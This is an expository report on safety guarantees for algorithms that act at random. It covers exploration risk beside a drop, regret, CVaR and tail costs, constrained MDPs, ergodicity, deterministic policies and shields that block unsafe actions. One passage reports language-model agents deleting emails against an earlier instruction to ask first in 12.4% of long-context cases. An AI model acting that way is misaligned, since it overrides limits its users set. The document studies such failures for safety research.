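# Safety guarantees for algorithms that choose actions at random

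## Why algorithms choose actions at random

Many programs that plan or learn choose some of their actions at random. Game-playing programs sample possible continuations before they move, robots in training try random movements to learn their effects, and language models draw each next word from a probability distribution. If a program always does the same thing in the same situation, an engineer can in principle work out what it will do and check whether the result is acceptable. When a program chooses at random, even an unlikely harmful action may occur, and it may only be possible to prove a limit on the probability of harm. A safety guarantee for such an algorithm is a limit of this kind, sometimes zero, together with the assumptions under which it holds.

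### A robot beside a drop

Suppose a delivery robot moves on a floor of square cells, with a drop along the south edge and walls on the other three sides. At each step it can go north, east, south or west. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is, and moving south from the southernmost row sends it into the drop, where it stays. The robot starts on the southernmost row, and its goal is 100 cells to the east on the same row. A delivery earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts a tiny amount, just enough to make the short route along the edge better than a detour through the rows further north.

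This is a small Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states (here the cells, plus one state for "fallen"), a set of actions (the four moves), the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. On a calm floor every move succeeds, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1, but outdoors a move can fail. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone on a similar grid that tries to fly north. It succeeds with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into a building. The building and the bottom of the drop are bad states, meaning states that the safety requirement rules out.

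A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each action. (Game theorists call it a strategy.) A stochastic policy gives at least two actions a positive probability in some situation. Writing π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks a in state s, the policy and the MDP together fix the probability of every possible run. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, compute it as a product, which for a policy that depends only on the current state is

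$$\Pr(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The probability of a run is found by multiplying two probabilities for each step: that the policy chooses the action taken, and that the environment responds with the state that follows. Adding up these products for all runs that end in the drop within n steps gives the probability of a fall within the horizon n.

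So far we have assumed that the robot knows which cell it is in. If a foggy camera gives it only a rough idea of how far away the edge is, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees noisy or incomplete signs of the state. A good policy then has to use the whole history of observations, or a running estimate of where the robot probably is. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls computing that estimate and the best policy exactly "wildly intractable". This also makes safety harder to ensure, because the robot can be beside the drop without seeing any sign of it.

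### What randomness is for

Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, as Murphy notes, so the MDP itself gives no reason to randomise. Here "optimal" means that no other policy has a higher expected total reward. A robot with a correct map of the floor and enough computing time should simply go east. But an algorithm can rely on this result only if someone can compute the policy, the probabilities are known, and they do not change in response to the policy. Each of these conditions can fail, and each failure gives a reason to randomise.

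One reason to use randomness is that exact computation is often infeasible. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues estimate that the video game Pac-Man has about 10¹⁶ reachable states on a small grid and 10²³ on the classical one, far more than exact methods can handle. Looking ahead only from the current state doesn't help much, since four possible moves at each of 20 steps give about 10¹² action sequences. A planner can instead sample some of the futures that begin with each action. It averages their simulated rewards, takes the action that looks best, and repeats the process from the resulting state. Monte-Carlo tree search (MCTS), usually in the form known as UCT, does this while building a tree of promising futures. The typical error of sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, regardless of the number of states. With 10,000 independent simulations, a planner can estimate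 a 2% chance of falling with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points.

When the probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn them, or at least learn how good each action is, by acting. This is called reinforcement learning. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never correct a bad estimate. For example, if a gust delays the robot on its first trip by the short route, it will avoid that route from then on and never discover that gusts are rare. So the agent sometimes takes an action that looks worse, to find out whether it is. This is called exploration, and using what the agent already knows is called exploitation.

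Fixed probabilities can't describe an opponent's behavior. A burglar who has watched a guard robot follow a fixed route knows where it will be at any minute. If the robot picks a new route at random each night, the burglar can't know tonight's route, even with perfect knowledge of the policy. Game theorists call such a random policy a mixed strategy, and against a well-informed opponent it can do better than any deterministic policy.

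### Where the chance sits

A sentence such as "the robot falls with probability 2%" is ambiguous unless it specifies which random events the 2% is calculated over. Those events can come from four sources.

One source of randomness is the environment. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) uses a grid with a cliff, where the agent moves in a random direction with probability ε, regardless of the action it selected. The paper tunes the setting so that a risky short route and a safe detour earn about the same expected reward, and expected reward therefore gives no reason to prefer the detour. The agent can't remove this randomness by changing how it selects actions. It can only choose a route where a random move matters less.

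Inside a planner, by contrast, the random events are simulated. A simulated fall harms nobody, and it helps the planner by lowering the average of the action that led to it. Only the action that the planner finally picks can cause harm. The planner can still pick a bad action if its simulations happen to include too few of the bad outcomes. For example, if a move leads to a fall once in 1,000 times, the probability that 500 simulations of it contain no fall is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Two runs of the same planner from the same cell may also pick different actions, even when the program always ends by choosing the action with the highest average.

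Randomness is most directly dangerous when it determines the action an algorithm executes. A real robot that explores by stepping south from the lowest row will break. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) gives the example of a helicopter, which may crash repeatedly under common exploration rules. Some danger can remain after exploration ends. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent acting on its best current knowledge may still choose an unsafe action, because that knowledge may be wrong.

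Last, training is itself random, because its result depends on the data that the learner happened to collect and on the seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. Murphy warns that results in reinforcement learning vary so much that valid conclusions are hard to draw from an experiment. This variation is easy to overlook in a probability of harm. Suppose that nine training runs in ten produce a policy that never falls, and one in ten produces a policy that falls on every trip. Averaged over training runs, the probability of a fall is 10%. But if a company trains once and installs the policy in a thousand robots, they all share the same seed, even though the wind blows independently on each. Either none of the robots will fall, or all of them will fall on every trip.

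### Two rules for exploring, and what they cost beside the drop

The simplest exploration rule is ε-greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it draws an action uniformly from all of them. With four actions and ε = 0.01, the action with the highest estimate has probability 0.9925, since the random draw can also pick it, and each of the others has probability 0.0025. The rule is used because it guarantees that the agent keeps trying every action.

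Now let the robot's learning be complete and flawless, so that its best-looking action is the right one in every cell, but leave the rule switched on. Beside the drop one action in four is fatal. Each step therefore carries a probability of 0.01 × ¼ = 0.0025 of a fall, and over 100 steps beside the drop

$$1-(1-0.0025)^{100}\approx 0.22 .$$

The robot falls on about 22% of such trips, even though its learned policy contains no errors. (The calculation counts only steps taken from edge cells, because a random step north moves the robot away from the edge for a while.) Over 1,000 steps, the risk of a fall rises to 92%. Könighofer and colleagues note more generally that an event with a very low probability at any one time will eventually happen with probability one. An engineer can lower ε, but getting the risk below 1% over 100 steps requires an ε of about 0.0004. The robot then tries any particular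 inferior action in a given cell only about once in 10,000 visits, so it learns very slowly.

Safety also depends on whether the learning rule accounts for the random steps. Q-learning, a standard rule, values each action as if the robot will always take the best actions afterwards. On a grid like this, it settles on the route along the edge, and the robot keeps falling as long as it explores. Sarsa, a similar rule, includes the exploratory steps in its values and settles on a longer route away from the edge. Neither rule labels any state as bad, and Sarsa's route avoids the edge only because falls reduce the reward.

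*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) criticized ε-greedy exploration for making no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. It added that more sophisticated exploration, which follows one coherent plan over many steps, could do more harm than scattered random actions. The grid example supports this. From the third row up, a robot needs three steps south in a row to fall. Under the ordinary rule with ε = 0.01, the chance that any given three steps are all random steps south is about 1.6 in 100 million. Murphy describes a variant in which the agent repeats a randomly drawn action for several steps, because this helps it escape when it is stuck. In that variant, the robot can fall after drawing south once and repeating it for three steps.

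Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an action depend on how good it looks. If Q̂(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, the rule is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\hat Q(s,a)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\hat Q(s,a')/\tau\big)},$$

where the temperature τ > 0 sets how evenly the choice spreads. Murphy compares the two rules for a pair of actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1:

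| Estimated values | ε-greedy probabilities | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.00 and 1.00 |

Softmax, in the last row, rarely chooses an action that looks terrible, but this isn't enough to make it safe beside a drop. The 0.00 is rounded from about 0.0003, which gives a 28% chance of at least one such action in 1,000 choices, and doubling the temperature multiplies that probability by more than fifty. A more serious problem is that the protection depends on the estimate. A robot that has never fallen and has no map may start with the same value for all four moves, and softmax then sends it over the edge with probability ¼ at its first step.

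### Language models as stochastic policies

A language model that samples its next word uses the same formula. Han and Hu (2026) define the MDP in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prompt together with all the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Transitions are therefore deterministic, and once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness comes from sampling. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. *N-GRPO* (2026) reviews the standard procedure, in which the program rescales the scores by a temperature, turns them into probabilities with softmax, and draws the next token from those probabilities.

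The function that selects each token is separate from the language model. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes it as taking the model's distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returning a token, and notes that it may also be deterministic. For agents built on language models, *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) counts the generation settings as part of the policy, including the temperature and "top-k", which restricts the selection to the k highest-scoring tokens. A parser extracts the agent's action from the finished text. The same trained model at two temperatures is therefore two policies, and a failure rate measured at one temperature does not apply to the other. Outputs too rare to appear in a test can also appear later, among millions of requests.

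### Regret

Theorists most often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the reward that it loses compared with the best policy it could have followed. Let V^π(s) be the expected total reward from state s under policy π, and V*(s) the highest such value that any policy achieves. If the algorithm uses policy π_k in episode k (one trip, for the robot) and the episode starts in state s₀ᵏ, then its regret over T episodes is

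$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s_0^{k})-V^{\pi_k}(s_0^{k})\right].$$

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses this definition and explicitly takes the expectation over starting states, actions, transitions, rewards and any randomness inside the algorithm, with only the MDP held fixed. A single average therefore covers the wind, the exploratory steps and chance variation between training runs.

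On a calm floor, ignoring the tiny penalty for each step, the best policy for the robot is worth 1 per trip. The flawless robot with ε = 0.01 is worth about 0.78, so its regret grows by about 0.22 with every trip. By the usual standard, a good algorithm's regret per trip shrinks towards zero. An algorithm can meet this standard even if, with a new robot on each trip, it sends its first 100 robots over the edge before learning never to lose another. Its total regret stays at 100, which averages 0.01 per trip over 10,000 trips and keeps falling as trips are added. An algorithm that leaves the robot standing at the start has a regret of 1 on every trip, the worst of the three, even though its robot never falls.

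## What a safety guarantee can say about a random process

The robot that never falls ranks last by regret, so regret can't also serve as a safety guarantee. A safety guarantee has to specify the harm itself, which random events its probability covers, and how many steps it holds for. In the table, each step adds a cost of zero or more for the harm it does, C is the total cost of one episode, and d is the budget for that total.

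| Guarantee | Exact statement | What the probability or average covers | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure safety | No possible run reaches a bad state | Nothing, since every possible run must be safe | Finite or infinite |
| Almost-sure safety | Pr(reach a bad state) = 0 | Random actions and the environment | Finite or infinite |
| Bounded probability | Pr(reach a bad state) ≤ ν | Random actions and the environment | Finite or infinite |
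| Bounded expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | All episodes | One episode |
| Bounded tail | The average of C over the worst fraction α of episodes is at most d | The costliest episodes | One episode |
| Confidence | One of the statements above holds with probability at least 1 − δ | The training data | As in that statement |

### Which guarantees imply which

Sure safety implies almost-sure safety, which implies any bound ν. For some goals "sure" and "almost-sure" differ. If the robot tosses a coin until it lands heads, it finishes with probability one, yet an endless run of tails is possible. For avoiding a bad state in a finite MDP they are equivalent, for a reason that *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) gives. A run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, and that finite beginning has a positive probability. So if the probability of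 a fall is exactly zero, no possible run contains one. (The argument can break down for continuous quantities such as wind speed, where every exact sequence of values has probability zero.)

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call a policy safe if the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the start is at most ν, the safety threshold. A problem is limit-sure if, for every positive ν, some policy meets that threshold, even if none meets a threshold of zero. They point out that the threshold applies to the whole tree of possible runs, whereas an observer sees only one path through it. A single run therefore can't show whether a policy meets a threshold of 1%, whether or not that run reaches a bad state.

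If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, then the expected cost is the probability of a fall, and a budget for expected cost limits that probability directly. With other costs, an average within budget can include episodes that far exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

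They therefore measure conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where F_C⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. In the example, with α = 0.1, it is 100. A policy whose CVaR is within the budget also has an average within the budget, and at most a fraction α of its episodes go over. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls a direct limit on that fraction a value-at-risk constraint, and describes CVaR as a conservative bound on it. CVaR is the stricter of the two because it also limits how far the bad episodes overshoot.

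*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) studies an even stricter requirement, the almost-sure constraint, under which every possible episode must stay within budget. It also considers an anytime constraint, which applies to the running total at every step. This matters when costs can be negative, as when refueling offsets the fuel a car has used. A car that runs out of fuel halfway can't reach the filling station at its destination.

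A trained system can stay within its cost budget on average and still far exceed it in the tail, its worst episodes. On a simulated navigation task called PointPush1, a method that Tetteh and Fleming built to control the tail averaged a cost of 20 against a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 204. No method they tested controlled the tail on navigation tasks with many hazards, while several did on walking and running tasks with a speed limit. They suggest that a method can control the tail only when episodes that are both safe and productive are common. That is plausible, but every success was on a walking or running task and every failure was on a navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the results.

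Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) use a different measure for planning in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the entropic risk (1/β) ln E[exp(βC)]. It approaches the ordinary average as β shrinks to zero and weights costly episodes more heavily as β grows. For the policy that costs 100 in one episode out of ten, it is about 77 at β = 0.1. It is useful for planning because, according to Santos and colleagues, it is the only risk measure that a planner can compute one step at a time, backwards from the end of the episode.

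All these statements assume that the probabilities are known. If a learner has to estimate them, its data may mislead it, and this adds a second layer of probability. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, keep the two layers apart. Their procedure takes a sample D of past disturbances and certifies a set X(D) of starting states. In this report's notation, the guarantee is

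$$\Pr_{D}\Big[\,\Pr_{\text{run}}\big[\text{safe forever from }x\big]\ge 1-\nu\ \text{ for all }x\in X(D)\Big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

The inner probability covers future disturbances and the outer one covers the sample. For a single robot, the chance that it is certified and still comes to harm is at most ν + δ. But, as with a shared training seed, a misleading sample can make the certificate wrong for a whole fleet at once.

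A guarantee can also sound stronger than it is. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves "zero constraint violation" during learning with probability at least 1 − δ. Zero violation here means that the policy in every training episode has an expected cost within the budget, but the actual cost of an episode may still exceed it.

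### How risk accumulates

The calculation for the robot beside the drop works for any independent risk p per step: over n steps, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% per step this comes to

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

over 1,000 steps. To keep the total below 1%, an engineer needs a risk of about 0.001% per step.

The sum of the risks at each step is an upper limit on the total risk, whether or not the steps are independent, so dividing an allowance among the steps is always sound. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk, divides an allowance δ equally among three kinds of risk and T steps, which leaves δ/(3T) for each kind at each step. Equal shares are simple but wasteful. A robot that spends most of its trip in the middle of the floor would do better to save its allowance for the steps beside the drop.

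*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching lower limit on the risk, assuming that after every safe history the next step carries a risk of at least p. Each step then multiplies the probability of having survived by at most 1 − p, so the risk over n steps is at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, again without assuming that the steps are independent. For any p above zero, this limit approaches 1 as n grows, so harm is eventually certain and no threshold below 1 can hold over an infinite horizon.

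Shen and colleagues apply this theorem to language-model agents that overlook an old instruction, such as to ask before deleting any email. When such an instruction appeared only in a long earlier conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task while violating it in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.0% when the latest request repeated it. If ten such tasks each carried a 12.4% risk whatever had happened before, the probability of at least one violation would be 73%. But the theorem requires a minimum risk that holds after every safe history, and the experiment measured an average, which can't establish that minimum.

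An infinite-horizon guarantee is possible if the risk shrinks fast enough. With a risk of 0.01/2ᵏ at step k, the total never exceeds 1%. With a risk of 0.001/k, the risks sum to infinity, so harm is eventually certain, but its probability after a million steps is still only about 1.4%. The long-run probability of harm may therefore be a poor guide to the risk during a robot's working life. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) finds an exponentially decreasing bound on the risk after time T, chooses T late enough to make this remaining risk negligible, and then only has to verify the period before T.

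Otherwise the system needs somewhere to go where the risk is exactly zero. Suppose a gust sometimes replaces the robot's move with a move south. On a floor with m rows, m consecutive gusts carry the robot into the drop from anywhere, and such a streak eventually occurs, so no cell is safe forever. If instead a gust can only push the robot back one cell after the robot has moved, a robot that keeps heading north never falls.

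Wu and colleagues prove a general version for continuous dynamics, a bounded safe region and independent disturbances. Some starting state gives the system a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They compute such a set from the range of the disturbances, without any data. The sample is then needed only to certify that the system reaches the set safely within a finite number of steps, so finite data can support a guarantee that covers unlimited time.

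### A coin toss that meets the budget

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost and a budget, in which the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is within the budget. Suppose that the delivery robot can take a risky route, which earns 10 on average and fails 20% of the time, or a safe route, which earns 4 and never fails. The budget for failure is 10%. If the robot takes the risky route with probability q, then

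$$\text{expected reward}=10q+4(1-q)=4+6q,\qquad \Pr(\text{failure})=0.2\,q\le 0.1 .$$

The best choice is q = ½. A fair coin earns 7, whereas the only deterministic policy within the budget earns 4. So constrained problems, unlike unconstrained ones, may have no deterministic optimal policy, as *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) finds the same pattern when sensors must limit their transmissions. If no deterministic policy is optimal in that problem, the optimal policy mixes two deterministic ones, one within the budget and one over it.

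Whether the coin-tossing policy is safe depends on whether its risk is measured before or after the toss. Before the toss, the risk is 10%, and the policy fails exactly as often as a single route with a 10% risk. Someone who judges the policy then, and cares only whether a failure occurs, has no reason to treat the two differently. After the toss, half of the runs carry double the allowed risk even though a risk-free route is available. If the limit is meant to protect whoever is on board at departure, the policy violates it half the time, and other passengers' safe trips do not make up for that.

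Two ways of tossing the coin can also both meet the 10% budget on the first trip but carry different risks over several trips. Suppose that a failure destroys the robot. If the robot tosses the coin before each trip, it has a 65% chance of failing within ten trips. If it tosses once and uses that result for every trip, its chance of failing within ten trips is either 89% or zero, depending on the toss, which averages to 45%.

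The same problem can arise without a coin. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must go through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A is more rewarding, but it may be rocky, and rocks damage the wheels, at a cost of 10. The budget for expected cost is 5. In a simplified version, the rover first gets a sign of whether A is rocky, and the sign is bad half of the time. The expected cost of A is 8 after a bad sign and 2 after a good one. The average is 5, which meets the budget, so the optimal policy takes tunnel A either way. In half of its runs, the rover enters A with an expected cost of 8, although tunnel B would keep it within the budget. The paper calls this "stochastic self-destruction". A planner that started afresh after the bad sign, with the same budget, would choose B.

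This policy is deterministic, so banning random actions would not prevent the behavior. The proposed remedy is to apply the budget after every history, so the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must always stay within it. If any policy satisfies this rule, some optimal policy is deterministic. In the route example, the rule excludes the risky route, which lowers the reward from 7 to 4.

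### Many runs and one long run

The average over many runs of a process can differ from the average over a single long run. If the two agree, the process is ergodic. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and on average one trip in 100 ends with somebody wrecking the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. Yet a robot that always goes through the crowd is eventually destroyed and earns nothing from then on, so its average per trip falls to zero over an endless run.

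The problem here comes more from the horizon than from the use of expected value. The average of 89 per trip applies only if the robot is working at the start of every trip. For one robot over n trips, the expected total on the direct route is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is lower than the safe route's total of 80n from the 23rd trip on.

A longer horizon doesn't help in another of their examples. A player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, to about 13,000 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with 50 of each ends with about 0.5. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts. When researchers trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on this game, its policies lost money too. Training it instead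 on a transformed return that tracks the growth of a single run produced a winning policy.

Baumann and colleagues note that a bad state the agent cannot leave also breaks ergodicity. A 1% failure rate across a fleet therefore does not mean that each robot spends 1% of its time in a failed state.

### Removing the randomness at deployment

One option is to remove the random choices after training, either by fixing the seed or by always taking the most probable action. If the flawless robot that still explores with ε = 0.01 always takes the most probable action, its risk of falling on a calm floor drops from 22% to zero. Engineers can also reproduce a failure more easily when the program responds to the same situation in the same way. McMahan makes a similar case for deterministic policies, using the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

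In constrained problems, however, the random choice may be what keeps the policy within its budget. If the robot in the route example restarts from the same seed before every trip, it gets the same result from its coin every time, so it fails either 20% of the time or never. The 10% now describes only the choice of seed, which someone makes once. (Against an opponent a fixed seed has a further drawback, because anyone who learns it can predict a mixed strategy.)

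Taking the most probable action can be just as damaging. With a budget of 12%, the best policy takes the risky route with probability 0.6. A robot that always takes the more probable route therefore takes the risky one on every trip, and its failure rate of 20% exceeds the budget. With a budget of 8%, the probability of the risky route is 0.4, so the robot always takes the safe route and its reward falls from 6.4 to 4.

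An engineer can instead look for the best deterministic policy from the outset. Linear programming efficiently finds the best stochastic policy for an expected-cost budget, but the deterministic problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. McMahan gives an efficient algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired for a single expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraint. Even approximation is intractable when the constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget.

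Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add noise to a deterministic policy during training and switch it off afterwards. They prove convergence to the best deterministic policy that keeps expected cost within a budget, provided among other things that the learner can't get stuck at a poor policy where the gradient vanishes. Their method does not recover the reward lost by requiring a deterministic policy. In the route example, the best deterministic policy still earns 4.

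Sometimes a deterministic policy can do as well as any random one. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) shows, under general assumptions, that a deterministic optimal policy exists if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. The policy can then use randomness in the environment instead of choosing at random. For example, the robot could take the risky route whenever the morning's temperature is above its median, assuming that temperature does not affect the risk. This policy is deterministic and earns 7, but half of its runs still carry double the allowed risk.

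A deterministic policy does not make the environment predictable either. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from five standard safe-learning algorithms on three navigation tasks. They switched off the random part of the action but used a new layout in each episode. The worst tenth of episodes still averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Uncertainty about training also remains, since fixing the seed of a bad training run only reproduces the same faulty policy.

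## Blocking unsafe actions before they are taken

An engineer can put a program called a shield between the policy and the world instead of checking or retraining the policy. The shield uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are too dangerous in the current state, and it prevents the agent from executing them both during and after training. Nobody needs to understand the agent's policy, which may be random.

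Könighofer and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a learning agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Post-shields are easier to add because the agent needs no changes, but they can disrupt learning. Suppose the robot beside the drop chooses south and the shield sends it east. If the learning rule credits the resulting reward to "south", the robot learns that south is a good move. The learning rule should instead credit the action the robot executed.

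With a stochastic policy, a shield can delete the unsafe actions from the distribution and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. For the flawless robot that explores with ε = 0.01, deleting "south" beside the drop raises the probability of going east from 0.9925 to about 0.995. The robot still explores to the north and west. On a calm floor, the shield reduces its risk of falling within 100 steps from 22% to zero.

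### Working backwards from a crash

In wind, blocking only the final move before a crash can be too late. The drone grid of Könighofer and colleagues has numbered columns and lettered rows, with row A in the south. In the part they work through, the drone can go north or east, and the wind may turn either move into a diagonal one to the northeast. Suppose a building fills cells 5A to 5D and the rest of the grid is open. From 4A, the wind can carry the drone into 5B whichever move it chooses, so neither move rules out a crash.

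The shield finds all such states by working backwards. It starts with the set D₀ of bad states and repeatedly adds every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome already in the set:

$$D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{\,s:\text{ for every action } a \text{ there is an } s'\in D_i \text{ with } P(s'\mid s,a)>0\,\}.$$

The computation stops when a round adds nothing to the set. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the model. On this grid it stops after three rounds, and each number below is the round in which that dangerous cell joins the set.

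| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | 1 | building |
| B | safe | safe | 2 | 1 | building |
| A | safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | building |

The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are safe cells. In 1A, for example, going east could end in 2A, so the shield permits only north. 2A is unsafe because three unlucky gusts in a row would carry the drone into the building whatever it did.

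Every safe cell has at least one permitted action, since otherwise the computation would have added the cell to the dangerous set. Every permitted action leads to another safe cell, whatever the wind does. A run that starts in a safe cell therefore never leaves the safe cells. This holds however the agent picks among the permitted actions, at random or not, so the shield gives every policy sure safety over an infinite horizon. The shield is also no stricter than necessary, because a policy with zero risk never chooses a blocked action.

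Könighofer and colleagues tested such an absolute shield on a delivery drone that shared its airspace with a second drone. The shield's model treated the second drone as trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent never had a collision, even in training, and took far less time than an unshielded agent to learn to make deliveries.

An agent that looks safe in tests may still need a shield. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but formal verification found inputs on which each would. In a further comparison, the agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield and zero with one. The shield overrode 5% to 11% of their actions, but because it checked every action, the overhead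 was 31- to 40-fold. Corsi and colleagues propose running the shield only in the regions where verification can't prove the agent safe.

### Small risks that add up

An absolute shield treats a one-in-a-million gust like a certain one. If a sensor can fail anywhere, every state may be dangerous, and the shield has no action left to permit. Engineers then have to accept some risk, and a shield has to measure it. Two numbers describe how risky a state is, the lowest and the highest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can produce from there:

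$$V_{\min}(s)=\min_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{reach a bad state from }s),\qquad V_{\max}(s)=\max_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{reach a bad state from }s).$$

Model checkers, which a later section covers, compute both. The lowest achievable risk after taking action a in state s is the average of V_min over the possible next states, Q_min(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_min(s′).

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use these numbers to define the δ-shield, which permits action a in state s if

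$$\delta\cdot Q_{\min}(s,a)\le V_{\min}(s).$$

This δ is a setting between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the confidence parameter. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, at δ = 0 it permits everything, and at δ = ½ it permits any action that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk. Because the shield compares each action with the safest one available, it always permits at least one action.

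An example from Heck and colleagues shows what can go wrong. It can be pictured as a drone that has to pass three buildings. At each of the first two, the drone can cut the corner, with a 10% chance of crashing, or go around at no risk. At the third, the only route carries a 10% risk. From the start, the lowest achievable risk is therefore 0.1 and the highest is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Before the second building, the lowest is 0.1 and the highest is 0.19, and before the third both are 0.1.

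With a safety threshold ν of 0.2, a drone may cut one corner, which gives it a crash probability of 0.19, but not both, which raises the probability to 0.271. A δ-shield with δ = ½ nevertheless permits both shortcuts. If the drone cuts the first corner and is careful from then on, its risk is 0.19. Half of that is 0.095, which is below 0.1, so the shield permits the shortcut. The calculation at the second building is the same. Both calculations assume that the drone will be careful afterwards, but the shield doesn't enforce this. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the safety requirement with high probability.

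Replacing the ratio with a fixed limit doesn't solve the problem. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, each offering a safe action and one that carries a 10% risk, and a limit of 10% for the whole chain. A shield that permits every action after which the remaining risk can still be kept to 10% permits the risky action at all four steps. If the agent takes it each time, the total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. They accept this weakness because shields that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) still uses such a limit. If every action in a state exceeds the limit, its shield permits only the safest one, whose risk may be far above the limit.

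These shields can be useful even without a guarantee for the whole run. In a windy grid, Könighofer and colleagues found that agents whose shield permitted a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps learned faster and collected more reward than agents with no shield or a zero-risk shield. In Pac-Man, the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, which assessed risk over only the next ten steps, too few to keep the agent from being encircled.

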